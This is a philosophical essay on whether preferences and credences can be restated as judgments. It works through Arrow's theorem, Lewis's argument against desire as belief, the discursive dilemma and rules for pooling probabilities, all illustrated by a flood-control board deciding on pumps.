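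Moon and Jackson seem willing to revise the theory in this way. They suggest that people rely on plain beliefs when little is at stake, which would include many everyday choices, and turn to beliefs about probability when the stakes rise. A realistic account of how busy people decide may have to depart from the standard theory anyway. Treating a plain belief as the judgment that something has a probability of 1 could preserve the standard theory, but it would give the treasurer contradictory beliefs about heavy rain, and Moon and Jackson don't accept that belief requires a credence of 1.

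Plain judgments may also matter before anyone has to choose. Pettit holds that credences guide behaviour, but judging lets us make up our minds on a question and so acquire credences we may need later. Judging also helps us draw finer distinctions and form new credences about them. The deputy's judgment that the barometer has fallen is not about a probability, but it leads her to judge that heavy rain is 70% probable. Schwarz could reply that a Bayesian who learns that the barometer has fallen becomes certain of it, and that this certainty is itself a credence.

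## Preferences restated as judgments about what is preferable

A board member's vote on the pumps depends on what she wants as well as how likely she thinks heavy rain is, so the clerk also needs a way to record wants in the minutes as judgments. Suppose the station has a grant for a new pump, a higher wall or better radar. The chair prefers the pump to the wall and the wall to the radar. List and Pettit represent a ranking like this as the set of comparisons the person accepts (*Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, 2004). The chair accepts that the pump is preferable to the wall, that the wall is preferable to the radar and that the pump is preferable to the radar, and she rejects the three opposite comparisons.

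Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, build the usual standards for a ranking into the logic, so that anyone whose judgments break one of them has contradicted themselves:

- Asymmetry: if *x* is preferable to *y*, then *y* is not preferable to *x*.
- Transitivity: if *x* is preferable to *y* and *y* is preferable to *z*, then *x* is preferable to *z*.
- Connectedness (also called completeness): of any two different options, one is preferable to the other.

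These standards suit rankings without ties. For rankings with ties, the clerk would write "at least as good as" and adjust the conditions.

Three options form three pairs, so there are eight (2³) ways to judge which member of each pair is preferable. Six of these match the six possible rankings. The other two are circular, and transitivity rules them out. One, for example, puts the pump above the wall, the wall above the radar and the radar above the pump. Rankings and consistent, complete sets of judgments therefore correspond one to one, so translating a ranking into judgments loses no information about it. The translation can also cover someone who cannot compare the wall with the radar, if the clerk drops connectedness and leaves that comparison out.

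### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, found that majority voting can turn sensible individual rankings into a circular collective one. Suppose the engineer ranks the wall first, then the radar, then the pump, and the treasurer ranks the radar first, then the pump, then the wall. With the chair's ranking, their judgments are these:

| Member | Pump preferable to wall | Wall preferable to radar | Radar preferable to pump |
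|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treasurer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. Its first two judgments imply, by transitivity, that the pump is preferable to the radar, and by asymmetry this contradicts its third. When we write preferences as judgments, a circular ranking is an inconsistent set of propositions. List and Pettit therefore treat Condorcet's cycle as one instance of a wider problem, in which a group contradicts itself by voting separately on connected propositions. A court can do the same when it votes on whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable.

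### Arrow's theorem

Other voting rules have similar problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when a group of two or more people must rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings meets all of his conditions. Dietrich and List show that for rankings without ties, each of these conditions matches a condition on judgments.

| Arrow's condition | Condition on judgments | What it requires of the board |
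|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Universal domain | The rule works whatever rankings the members have |
| The collective ranking is asymmetric, transitive and connected | The collective judgments are consistent and complete | The board ranks all the options and never in a circle |
| Weak Pareto principle | Unanimity principle | If every member judges the pump preferable to the wall, so does the board |
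| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Independence | The board's judgment about the pump and the wall depends only on the members' judgments about those two |
| No dictator | No dictator | There is no member whose judgments the board always adopts |

They derive Arrow's theorem from a more general one about propositions of any kind. By that theorem, if a set of propositions is connected closely enough, only a dictatorship meets the first four conditions. Comparisons among three or more options are connected closely enough for two reasons. First, three comparisons that form a cycle are contradictory only when all three are taken together, and reversing any two of them removes the contradiction. Second, we can get from any comparison to any other by a chain of inferences, each using further comparisons as premises. For example, given that the wall is preferable to the radar, we can infer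 from "the pump is preferable to the wall" that the pump is preferable to the radar.

The proof is short for a board of three. Members *carry* a comparison if the board accepts it whenever they all accept it and the others all reject it. Independence guarantees that the board's judgment on a comparison depends only on which members accept that comparison.

1. Members who carry one comparison carry them all. Suppose the chair and the engineer carry "pump over wall". Let both rank the options pump, wall, radar, and let the treasurer rank them wall, radar, pump. The board accepts "pump over wall" because those two carry it, and "wall over radar" because everyone agrees. By transitivity it accepts "pump over radar", which only the chair and the engineer accept, so they carry that as well. Further steps of this kind reach every comparison.
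2. Some members carry comparisons exactly when the remaining members do not. If the chair and the engineer put the pump above the wall and the treasurer puts the wall above the pump, the board must accept one of these comparisons and reject the other.
3. At least one member carries comparisons alone. Otherwise, by step 2, any two members would carry them, and the rankings in Condorcet's example would force the board into a cycle.
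4. Suppose the chair is such a member. Then the treasurer is not. If she were, let the chair rank the options radar, pump, wall, the treasurer wall, radar, pump, and the engineer radar, wall, pump. The chair alone accepts "pump over wall" and the treasurer alone accepts "wall over radar", so the board accepts both, and therefore "pump over radar". But all three members put the radar above the pump, so the board must do so too, which is a contradiction.

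The argument in step 4 also rules out the engineer, and step 2 rules out the engineer and the treasurer acting together. Nobody can carry a comparison without the chair, so by step 2 the board accepts whatever the chair accepts, which makes the chair a dictator.

List and Pettit had earlier proved a similar theorem about ranking judgments. They did not need the unanimity principle, but they required the rule to give all members equal weight and to treat every pair of options the same way, which is more than Arrow required. *Ranking judgments in Arrow's setting* derives their theorem from Arrow's. So for rankings, theorems about judgments can imply theorems about preferences and vice versa, but neither derivation is evidence that a preference is a judgment.

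Restating judgments in general as preferences is harder. The obvious method is to treat each complete set of answers as an option and say that a judge prefers the set she accepts. If a court has to answer two independent yes-or-no questions, there are four such sets. A judge's answers show which set she ranks first, but the other three could be in any of six orders, so we would have to invent the rest of her ranking. Dietrich and List suspect that a translation in this direction would be hard to construct and leave open whether a useful one exists.

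### Strength of preference

Dietrich and List acknowledge that their translation covers only rankings, which do not show how much more someone wants one option than another. Suppose the chair and her deputy both rank the pump first, the wall second and the radar third, so their sets of judgments are identical. Suppose also that, on a scale where the pump counts as 1 and the radar as 0, the wall is worth 0.9 to the chair and 0.2 to the deputy. A coin toss between the pump and the radar is worth 0.5 to both. Given a choice between that toss and the wall for certain, the chair would choose the wall and the deputy would choose the toss.

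The clerk can record the difference if she counts gambles among the options. The chair judges that the wall is preferable to a gamble with an 89% chance of the pump and an 11% chance of the radar, but that the gamble is preferable to the wall if the chance of the pump is 91%. This places the chair's utility for the wall between 0.89 and 0.91, much as comparisons with lottery tickets can reveal a credence. The chair's judgments about gambles must meet further conditions for any utilities to fit them. The clerk can also record judgments about differences. The chair would accept that the wall improves on the radar nine times as much as the pump improves on the wall.

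Neither method shows whether the chair wants the pump more than the treasurer wants the radar. If we multiplied all the chair's utilities by 100, all her judgments about gambles and ratios of differences would stay the same. To record that one person's preference is stronger than another's, the clerk would need a sentence that compares the two people and an account of what would make that sentence true.

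Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, notes that "believing that something is good to some degree" is ambiguous, because the degree may belong to the belief or to the goodness. A board member who is certain that the radar would be fairly good differs from one who is unsure whether it would be excellent or useless. Both may want it equally, so we cannot tell which judgment a member holds from a single number for the strength of their desire.

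### Matters of taste

If Maria prefers tea to coffee and Tom prefers coffee to tea, neither need be mistaken. But if their preferences are restated as judgments about what is preferable, Maria judges that tea is preferable to coffee and Tom judges the reverse. These judgments cannot both be true, because if tea is preferable to coffee, then coffee is not preferable to tea. The restatement therefore introduces a disagreement that Maria and Tom do not have.

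She can avoid this by writing that tea is preferable by Maria's standards and coffee by Tom's. The two judgments are then compatible, but judgments of this kind are harder to combine. Suppose all three board members want tea at their meetings. Each accepts that tea is preferable by his or her own standards, so they accept three different propositions. Under the unanimity principle, the board should accept any proposition that all the members accept, but the principle doesn't apply here because only one member has considered each proposition. To conclude that tea is preferable for the board, the clerk needs a separate principle that links the members' standards to the board's.

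Dietrich and List anticipate the objection that preferences are more like desires than beliefs, and suggest another reading. The proposition could be that tea is *socially* preferred to coffee, and a member's set could contain the propositions that he or she wants to be true. Maria and Tom then want incompatible things without either believing anything false. The theorem still holds, because it depends only on which propositions are consistent with one another. But this reading no longer treats the member's attitude as a judgment. The comparison is part of the proposition, and the member wants the proposition to be true instead of judging that it is.

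The original translation works better for the grant. The chair and the engineer both want to prevent floods, but they disagree about whether the pump or the wall would prevent more. Each can use flood records to try to change the other's mind. If "preferable" meant only "preferable by my standards", the clerk would miss this disagreement. So no single meaning of "preferable" suits every preference, and to choose the right one the clerk has to know whether a preference rests on a shared aim or only on taste.

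### Judging one thing preferable and wanting another

Suppose a deputy on the night shift judges that checking the basin is preferable to staying by the heater. But he wants to stay more than he wants to check, and he stays. Philosophers call this weakness of will. If his preference were just his judgment, he would prefer to check the basin, and we could not explain why he stayed.

Someone who equates preferences with judgments about what is preferable can say that the deputy never really made the judgment, or that he changed his mind when he felt the cold. Both things happen, but a deputy who reproaches himself all evening without getting up seems to have kept his judgment. Restricting the claim to rational agents excludes him, but then the translation no longer covers everyone whose preferences the clerk must record. She could also write that staying is "preferable as far as his choices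 show". As with the gambler who bet against his own probability judgment, this phrase preserves the information only because it reports the preference that the judgment was supposed to replace.

People sometimes seem to act against their desires because of what they judge to be good. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, describes a case in which your department must hire one of two philosophers. Neiss is your affable old friend, and Meane is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job.

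Lewis defends David Hume's view that only desires move us to act, while beliefs guide us in satisfying them. He replies that some desires are "warm", meaning that we feel enthusiasm and enjoy the thought of fulfilling them, and others are "cold". On his account, your cold desire to hire the best candidate outweighed your warm desire for Neiss's company. This is plausible, but it makes Hume's view hard to test. The main evidence for the cold desire is the vote it is meant to explain, and the belief that hiring Meane would be good explains the vote just as well.

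Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires are supposed to change the world to fit them. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) rejects this way of distinguishing them, but recalls Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration of it, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the shopper's basket doesn't match his list, he should change the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he should change the list. If preferences are judgments, the deputy's state would have to respond to facts as a belief does and move him to act as a desire does. It should disappear if he learns that the basin has an automatic alarm and doesn't need checking, and otherwise it should get him out of his chair. One state could do both, but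 the weak-willed deputy's judgment responds to the facts without getting him out of his chair.

A judgment may also fail to motivate. Someone with severe depression may judge that phoning a friend is preferable to staying in bed, yet feel no inclination to phone. Some philosophers use such cases to argue that moral judgments need not motivate, and combine this with Hume's view of motivation. Swartzer, in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, denies that the cases support this combination, because the argument relies on an unspecified general constraint on motivational states. The argument needs such a constraint because depression can also leave people unmoved by things they still seem to want. If a desire can persist without motivating anyone, a judgment's failure to motivate does not show that it isn't a desire.

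### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis also argued mathematically against a stronger version of the translation, which includes strength of desire. According to the "desire-as-belief" thesis, a rational agent desires *A* exactly to the extent that she believes *A* to be good. If *G* is the proposition that *A* is good and *V*(*A*) is the strength of her desire for *A*, then

*V*(*A*) = Cr(*G*).

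For simplicity, suppose that things are either good or not, and that desires, like credences, run from 0 to 1. The argument uses a standard formula from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory:

*V*(*A*) = Σ Cr(*w* given *A*) × *u*(*w*).

Here *w* stands for a possible world, meaning a complete way things might be, and *u*(*w*) is how much the agent values it. The formula adds up the values of all the worlds, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks that world is if *A* is true, so worlds in which *A* is false get no weight.

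Lewis's first proof was complicated, and he gave a simpler one in a sequel in 1996. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, and Williams both set it out:

1. Suppose the agent learns *A* and conditionalizes. Her new credences already take *A* as given, so supposing *A* again makes no difference, and *V*(*A*) stays the same. Call this invariance.
2. By the desire-as-belief thesis, *V*(*A*) was equal to Cr(*G*) before she learned *A* and is equal to Cr(*G* given *A*) afterwards.
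3. Therefore Cr(*G* given *A*) = Cr(*G*). In other words, *A* and *G* are independent, and this must hold for every set of credences that a rational agent could have.
4. But an agent for whom *A* and *G* are independent can learn something that makes them dependent.

For example, let *A* be the proposition that the council will pay for a second pump, and let *G* be the proposition that paying for it would be good. The treasurer has a credence of 0.5 in each and treats them as independent. An adviser she trusts completely says, "Either the council will pay, or it will be passing up something good." This is equivalent to "*A* or *G*", so it rules out only the case in which the council doesn't pay and paying would not be good.

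| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The council pays, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council pays, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council does not pay, but paying would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council does not pay, and paying would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| *Total credence that paying is good* | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| *The same, given that the council pays* | 1/2 | 1/2 |

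The adviser's remark doesn't rule out any case in which the council pays or change how likely those cases are relative to one another, so Jeffrey's formula keeps the treasurer's desire for the council to pay at 1/2. The desire-as-belief thesis implies that it should now be 2/3.

Hájek and Pettit note that claiming only an approximate match between desires and such credences does not help, because the gap can be large. If the treasurer had started with a credence of only 0.01 that the council would pay, and all else had been the same, the remark would have raised her credence in *G* from 0.5 to about 0.99, but her desire would still have been 0.5. They also report that other philosophers have proved similar results for versions of the thesis without degrees.

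The argument concerns the claim that a certain strength of desire always goes with a certain credence in the same evaluative proposition. It doesn't affect the clerk's record of who prefers what, since she can write a new entry whenever a preference changes.

### Expected goodness

In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replaces the thesis with one consistent with decision theory, that a rational person's degree of desire for a thing equals its expected goodness. If being good counts as 1 and not being good as 0, the expected goodness of the council's paying is the treasurer's credence that paying is good, conditional on the council paying. This credence is 1/2 both before and after the adviser's remark, as Jeffrey's formula requires.

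The clerk could therefore translate the strength of a desire into a conditional credence about goodness. But the clerk would then be wrong to record the unconditional judgment that paying is 2/3 likely to be good, although the treasurer would naturally report it. Broome thinks that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept his thesis, because it relates the strength of a desire to opinions about goodness without implying that the desire is one of those opinions or that such an opinion could move anyone to act. Williams grants that the thesis works for judgments about complete outcomes, but says it is natural to also want an account of judgments about less complete outcomes, such as the belief that giving some money to charity is good.

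### Rejecting invariance

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that a defender of desire as belief could adopt causal decision theory. Jeffrey's formula measures how welcome the news of *A* would be, whereas causal decision theory measures how much good it would do to bring *A* about. Suppose a dry night is worth 1 to the engineer and a night of heavy rain 0. Her credence in a dry night is 0.5, and it would be 0.9 given a high barometer reading. By Jeffrey's formula, her desire for a high reading is 0.9. By the causal measure it is 0.5, because pushing the needle up would not change the weather. If she then sees that the reading is high, her credence in a dry night and the causal measure both rise to 0.9. So on this measure, learning *A* can change how much one desires *A*, and the first step of Lewis's argument fails.

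Williams argues that this only delays the problem. An agent may be certain exactly how the outcomes she cares about depend on whether *A* is true. On one standard formulation of causal decision theory, the two measures agree for such an agent, so Lewis's original argument applies to her. Williams finds one formulation in which the argument cannot be stated, but thinks there are other reasons to reject that formulation. Byrne and Hájek also offer two replies that don't depend on causal decision theory: that Lewis's proof applies only to extremely idealised agents, and that decision theory cannot express what Hume's opponents believe.

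In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) reject invariance for a different reason. After the adviser's remark, learning that the council will pay would lower the treasurer's credence that paying is good from 2/3 to 1/2. If she thinks that *A* and its goodness are connected in this way, they say, it is no surprise that her desire for *A* changes when she learns *A*. So we have no reason to accept invariance in the cases where Lewis's argument depends on it.

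Under Jeffrey's formula, invariance follows as long as the agent's values for complete worlds stay the same, so Bradley and List must let those values change. Lewis thought they should not change, because a complete world already includes the facts about what is good in it. Bradley and List reply with the example of a decathlon. Someone who is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump will prefer worlds in which the standard for a good athlete favours jumpers. If she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might instead prefer worlds in which it favours sprinters. A defender of Lewis can answer that each complete world specifies both her results and the standard. The news changes the results she expects, which may change the standard she hopes for without changing how much she values any complete world.

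### Restricting what one can learn

Bradley and List also show that the desire-as-belief thesis and invariance can both hold if we limit what the agent learns. They divide each world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and set the world's probability to the product of the two parts' probabilities. If *A* is purely factual and *G* purely evaluative, they are then independent, and they remain so as long as the agent learns only facts. This restriction excludes the adviser's remark, which mixes fact and value.

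The restriction is severe, because we learn from mixed remarks all the time. Judgments about what is good are also rarely purely evaluative. Whether a second pump would be good depends on how often the town will flood, so a weather report could change the treasurer's credence in *G*. Bradley and List say that the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to complete descriptions of the facts, and that for other propositions the strength of a desire may differ from the credence. That version would have little bearing on the council's decision.

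Williams also doubts that an agent could rationally learn and conditionalize on every proposition. He thinks it may be impossible to receive purely factual information about *A* without changing one's views about what is good. If so, Lewis cannot assume that conditionalizing always produces a rational state of mind. Anyone who gives this reply still has to say how the treasurer should respond to the adviser, since what he told her was easy enough to understand.

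### Letting the proposition change

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but reject the assumption that *G* is the same proposition for every agent at every time. Lewis refutes the thesis that, for each *A*, one proposition matches the desire for *A* whatever the agent's credences and values are. Hájek and Pettit replace it with the weaker thesis that, given an agent's credences and values, each *A* has a matching proposition. When the adviser speaks, the treasurer's credences change, and the proposition she expresses by "paying is good" may change too. Her credence in the old proposition is now 2/3, but her credence in the new one can still be 1/2.

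Lewis had already considered this idea in 1996 and thought it too easy, since some proposition will have the required probability as long as the agent's credences take enough different values. But an agent's credences may take too few values. If the treasurer distinguished only the three cases left in the table, every proposition would have a credence of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and none would match a desire of 1/2. Hájek and Pettit mention this kind of gap. A more serious worry is that a proposition chosen only for its probability may have nothing to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit therefore look for theories of value on which the content of an evaluative judgment depends on the agent's state of mind.

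One such theory holds that "*A* is good" means that the speaker approves of *A*. Another identifies the right option for an agent with the one that produces the most good by that agent's own expectations. On this second theory, running the pumps at the pumping station is right for the chair, who expects the damage to exceed the cost of pumping, and wrong for the engineer, who expects the damage to be less than that cost. If their credences changed, the content of "running the pumps is right for me" would change too.

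The drawback is that people who seem to disagree may not contradict each other. If the chair says that a second pump would be good and the treasurer denies it, each describes only her own approval, and both may be right. Hájek and Pettit reply that speakers usually assume they think alike, so a difference between them is a sign that something has gone wrong with at least one of them. They find this especially plausible for judgments about what is right, because two people with different credences may have different information and can learn from each other. The reply is less convincing for Maria and Tom, who have no reason to think that a difference over tea shows a mistake. But they also have no disagreement to explain, so for matters of taste it is an advantage that the content changes with the speaker.

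### The parallel with "likely"

Lewis's argument resembles the proof that no fixed proposition can serve as the content of "heavy rain is likely". In each case, a philosopher claims that a state of mind always goes with an attitude to a certain proposition. The critic then supposes that the agent learns something about that proposition and the original one together ("heavy rain is likely and it won't fall" in one case, "*A* or *G*" in the other), after which the state and the attitude no longer go together. Hájek and Pettit's solution corresponds to that of Lennertz, who lets the proposition about probability vary with the agent's evidence and credences. Hájek and Pettit say that their idea came partly from an earlier dispute over whether the probability of a conditional is a conditional probability, in which Bas van Fraassen answered Lewis by letting the content of a conditional vary with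 the speaker.

The argument about desire assumes that learning *A* leaves the desire for *A* unchanged, and the proof about "likely" needs no such premise. Nobody on either side disputes that the engineer's credence in heavy rain must fall to 0 when she learns that no heavy rain fell. The premise about desire is a substantive claim, and Byrne and Hájek find grounds for denying it, as do Bradley and List. A defender of desire as belief therefore has a reply that a defender of credences as probability judgments lacks. But even a successful reply to Lewis would show only that the strength of a rational agent's desire can match her credence about what is good, and the deputy by the heater would still have a judgment that did not get him out of his chair.

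## Ascribing judgments, probabilities and preferences to groups

The pumping-station board contradicted itself when it voted on which improvement was preferable, and it can also contradict itself on questions of fact. Suppose it must decide whether to warn the households downstream. The members vote on whether heavy rain will fall (*p*), whether the basin will overflow if heavy rain falls (if *p* then *q*), and whether the basin will overflow (*q*).

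| Member | Heavy rain will fall | If heavy rain falls, the basin will overflow | The basin will overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Treasurer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. The engineer expects heavy rain but thinks the basin will hold it, and the treasurer thinks heavy rain would cause an overflow but expects none. The majority, however, accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes it as a generalised version of the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars had identified in courts with several judges.

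### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. They considered every rule that turns the members' judgments into group judgments, and imposed four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any consistent and complete judgments that the members might have.
- Anonymity: if two members swap all their answers, the group's answers stay the same.
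- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent and complete.

No rule meets all four when the propositions are connected as they are here. The table is enough to prove this for a board of three, if we read "if *p* then *q*" as logicians do, so that it is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. Two members accept *p*, two accept "if *p* then *q*", and two accept not-*q*. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of members who accept a proposition can matter, so the board must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the board accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations, so it judges that no heavy rain will fall and that "if *p* then *q*" is false. But that conditional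 is false only if heavy rain falls, so these two judgments contradict each other.

A suitable division of votes has the same effect on any larger board with an odd number of members. On a board with an even number, half the members may accept *p* and half reject it, and the board must then accept either both *p* and not-*p* or neither.

A group can avoid this result by suspending judgment on some questions, which means giving up completeness. But *The Joint Aggregation of Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* proves that if the group's beliefs must still be consistent and closed under logical consequence, the other three conditions allow it to believe only what every member believes. The board would then have no opinion on any of its three questions. The paper treats this as a decisive reason to reject systematicity.

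Without systematicity, the board can vote on some propositions and deduce the rest. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, points out that the ideal of deliberative democracy doesn't settle which to vote on. If the board votes on the premises, it concludes that the basin will overflow and warns the houses, although two of its three members think the basin will hold. If it votes on the conclusion, it issues no warning but has to give up one of the premises, and the vote doesn't determine which. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, regards voting on the premises as a firmer basis for treating a group as an agent, because we expect an agent to have beliefs about its reasons.

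But Moen also argues that these procedures tempt members to vote dishonestly. Suppose the engineer cares most about avoiding a false alarm. She believes that heavy rain will fall, but if she votes that it won't, the board rejects that premise and has no grounds for a warning. The board's official view is then that heavy rain will not fall, although two of its members believe that it will. An observer who treated the board as an agent would look for the weather data behind this view and find none, because the engineer's motives explain it. Moen concludes that ascribing beliefs to a group reliably explains and predicts its behaviour only under ideal circumstances.

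This is less serious if the board acts on the forecast in its minutes. If it sends the night crew home because the forecast is for a dry night, the ascribed belief still predicts its behaviour, even though the belief is false and came about oddly. Moen's argument is stronger when an observer wants to know how the board will respond to new evidence. A falling barometer would change an honest board's forecast, but it might only make this engineer more determined to vote no.

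### Pooling probabilities

A group can combine its members' credences instead. *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation* considers rules by which juries would combine jurors' probability estimates rather than their verdicts. The simplest method is to take the average. If the board's members have credences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 in heavy rain, the board's probability is 0.6 for heavy rain and 0.4 for no heavy rain.

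Averaging credences one proposition at a time never turns coherent credences into incoherent ones. If *p* and *r* cannot both be true, each member's credence in "*p* or *r*" is the sum of their credences in *p* and in *r*, so the same is true of the averages. Averaging gives coherent results even for the votes in the table. If each member is certain of every answer, the averages are 2/3 for heavy rain, 2/3 for the conditional and 1/3 for an overflow. These are coherent because they result from giving each member's view of the night a probability of 1/3.

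According to *The Joint Aggregation of Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner showed that when there are three or more possibilities, only weighted averages of the members' probabilities meet two conditions. The group's probability for each possibility must depend only on the members' probabilities for it, in the same way for every possibility, and the group must give 0 to anything to which every member gives 0. Kevin McConway had published a closely related result in 1981. So although no acceptable rule for judgments can meet systematicity, many rules for probabilities meet a very similar condition, including the plain average, which weights all members equally.

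These rules also have drawbacks. Suppose the chair has a credence of 0.9 in heavy rain and 0.9 in a high tide, the treasurer has 0.1 in each, and both consider the two events independent. Their credences in both happening are then 0.81 and 0.01. The averages are 0.5 for heavy rain, 0.5 for a high tide and 0.41 for both, whereas independence would require 0.25 for both. As a group, they would therefore treat a high tide as strong evidence of heavy rain, although neither of them thinks it is evidence of rain.

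The connection that averaging introduces is sometimes real. The paper gives the example of probabilities that match frequencies in separate samples of the same size. If the chair's figures come from 100 winter nights and the treasurer's from 100 summer nights, heavy rain and high tides do go together in the combined records. But if both members studied the same nights and disagree, averaging their figures produces a connection that nobody has observed.

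A group's credence can also depend on whether its members average their credences before or after learning new evidence. Suppose the chair has a credence of 0.8 that the barometer will fall, and 0.9 in heavy rain if it does, while the treasurer's figures are 0.2 and 0.4. If they average first, the group's credence is 0.5 in a fall and (0.72 + 0.08)/2, or 0.40, in a fall followed by heavy rain. When they learn that the barometer has fallen, they conditionalize and get 0.40/0.5, or 0.8, for heavy rain. If they learn of the fall first and then average, they get (0.9 + 0.4)/2, or 0.65. At a pumping cost of £7,000, only the credence of 0.8 would justify running the pumps, so whoever reads the barometer could influence the decision by choosing when to report the fall.

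### Three pumps

The advantages of averaging credences don't carry over to probability judgments, even if credences can be restated as such judgments. Suppose that exactly one of the station's three pumps is faulty, and each member is certain that a different pump is the faulty one.

| | Pump 1 is faulty | Pump 2 is faulty | Pump 3 is faulty | One of the three is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
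| Engineer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Treasurer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Majority vote on probability judgments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The clerk gets the last row by restating each credence as a judgment. The board then votes on "the probability that pump 1 is faulty is at least *x*" for every value of *x*. Whenever *x* is above 0, only the chair votes yes, so the majority rejects the sentence and the probability must be 0. The same happens with pumps 2 and 3. But the board also judges unanimously that one of the pumps is faulty, so its probability judgments can't all be true. This is the same discursive dilemma as before, but with sentences about probabilities instead of the weather.

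When the number of members is odd, voting on "at least *x*" always gives the median, the middle member's figure. For heavy rain, at least two members accept "at least *x*" for every *x* up to 0.7, so the vote yields 0.7, whereas the average is 0.6. List notes that, under plausible assumptions, nobody can gain by misreporting their attitude when the group uses the median. Suppose pumping costs £6,200, so that it is worth doing if the probability of heavy rain is above 0.62. The chair could raise the average to 0.63 by claiming to be certain of heavy rain, but the median would stay at 0.7 whatever higher figure she claimed. However, as the three pumps show, the median can make the group's probabilities incoherent.

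Averaging keeps the board coherent, but when we restate its results as judgments, they violate the conditions that judgment aggregation imposes. The board then judges that pump 1 has a 1/3 probability of being faulty. The chair puts that probability at 1 and the other members put it at 0, so all of them agree that it is not 1/3, but the board fails to accept this.

Independence fails as well. Suppose all three members became certain that pump 1 was sound. They would again all reject "the probability is 1/3", but the average would now be 0, so the board would reject the sentence too. The members judge this sentence the same way in both situations, but the board does not. The board's figure depends on each member's answer to the question "How probable is it that pump 1 is faulty?" The translation splits each answer into judgments on many separate sentences, and a rule that considers those sentences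 one at a time cannot take into account how far apart the members' answers are.

A defender of the translation can fairly reply that independence should apply to whole questions, with the clerk treating all the sentences about one probability as a single item. Averaging then satisfies independence. The failure of unanimity is harder to dismiss, and it depends on what kind of probability the members are judging. If each member means the probability given their own evidence, they are judging different propositions, and the board's figure of 1/3 contradicts none of their judgments. But if they are all judging the same fact, the board endorses a figure that every member believes is false. The members may still have good reason to adopt it as a compromise.

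The board could respect unanimity by accepting only the probability judgments that all its members accept. This never leads to a contradiction, but it makes the board's judgments imprecise. The board would judge only that the probability of heavy rain is between 20% and 90%. The expected damage with the pumps off would then be anywhere from £2,000 to £9,000, which doesn't settle whether to spend £8,000 on pumping.

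If the board applies a threshold of 0.6 to the averages, its judgments become inconsistent again. It judges each pump to be sound, because each has a 2/3 probability of being sound, but it also judges that one of them is faulty. This is a lottery paradox with three tickets, although every member's beliefs are consistent. *The Joint Aggregation of Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* argues that a group can only choose arbitrarily between symmetrically conflicting opinions, so the board should suspend judgment about which pump is faulty.

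The paper also shows that Leitgeb's stability rule can link beliefs to credences for both the members and the group under some ways of combining credences. It cannot do so if the group takes weighted averages of credences and combines beliefs by a rule that treats all members and all possibilities alike. Suppose two members know that one of two pumps is faulty. One has a credence of 0.99 that it is pump 1, and the other has a credence of 0.6 that it is pump 2. By the stability rule, each believes that the pump they suspect is the faulty one. A rule that treats members and possibilities alike cannot favour either pump on the basis of these beliefs alone. But the average credence that pump 1 is faulty is 0.695, so by the stability rule the pair should believe that pump 1 is faulty. A board that records its judgments and its probabilities separately may therefore find that the two records conflict.

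### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

The board's probability of heavy rain could be 0.6 or 0.7 for the same members' credences, depending on the rule used to combine them. List distinguishes three kinds of group opinion, and we need to know which kind we mean before asking which probability is the board's opinion.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes, such as a majority view or an average credence. It always depends on a rule for summarising, and List thinks it is a mistake to look for one without such a rule. An outsider can ascribe an aggregate attitude to people who have never met, such as everyone born in a certain year. Because it is only a summary, it need not be consistent.

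Markets also produce aggregate attitudes. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a candidate wins and sells for 50 cents. List says we can interpret that price as the market's credence of 1/2 that the candidate will win. If a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate loses sold for 40 cents, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and be certain of receiving $1. Such purchases would push the prices up until they added up to $1. The market's credences thus tend to become coherent, but only because traders seek profit. These credences may differ from a poll's results, since well-informed people have more reason to trade and some traders bet on what other traders think.

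An attitude is common in a group when every member holds it, believes the others hold it, believes the others believe that everyone holds it, and so on. Common attitudes help people to act together. List gives the example of banknotes, which keep their value because people commonly believe that they are valuable. If each member's attitudes are consistent, so are the common ones. The pumping board has no common credence in heavy rain, because its members' credences differ. But if they have told one another their figures, they can have a common judgment that heavy rain is at least 20% probable, which is an agreement that a list of their exact credences would not show.

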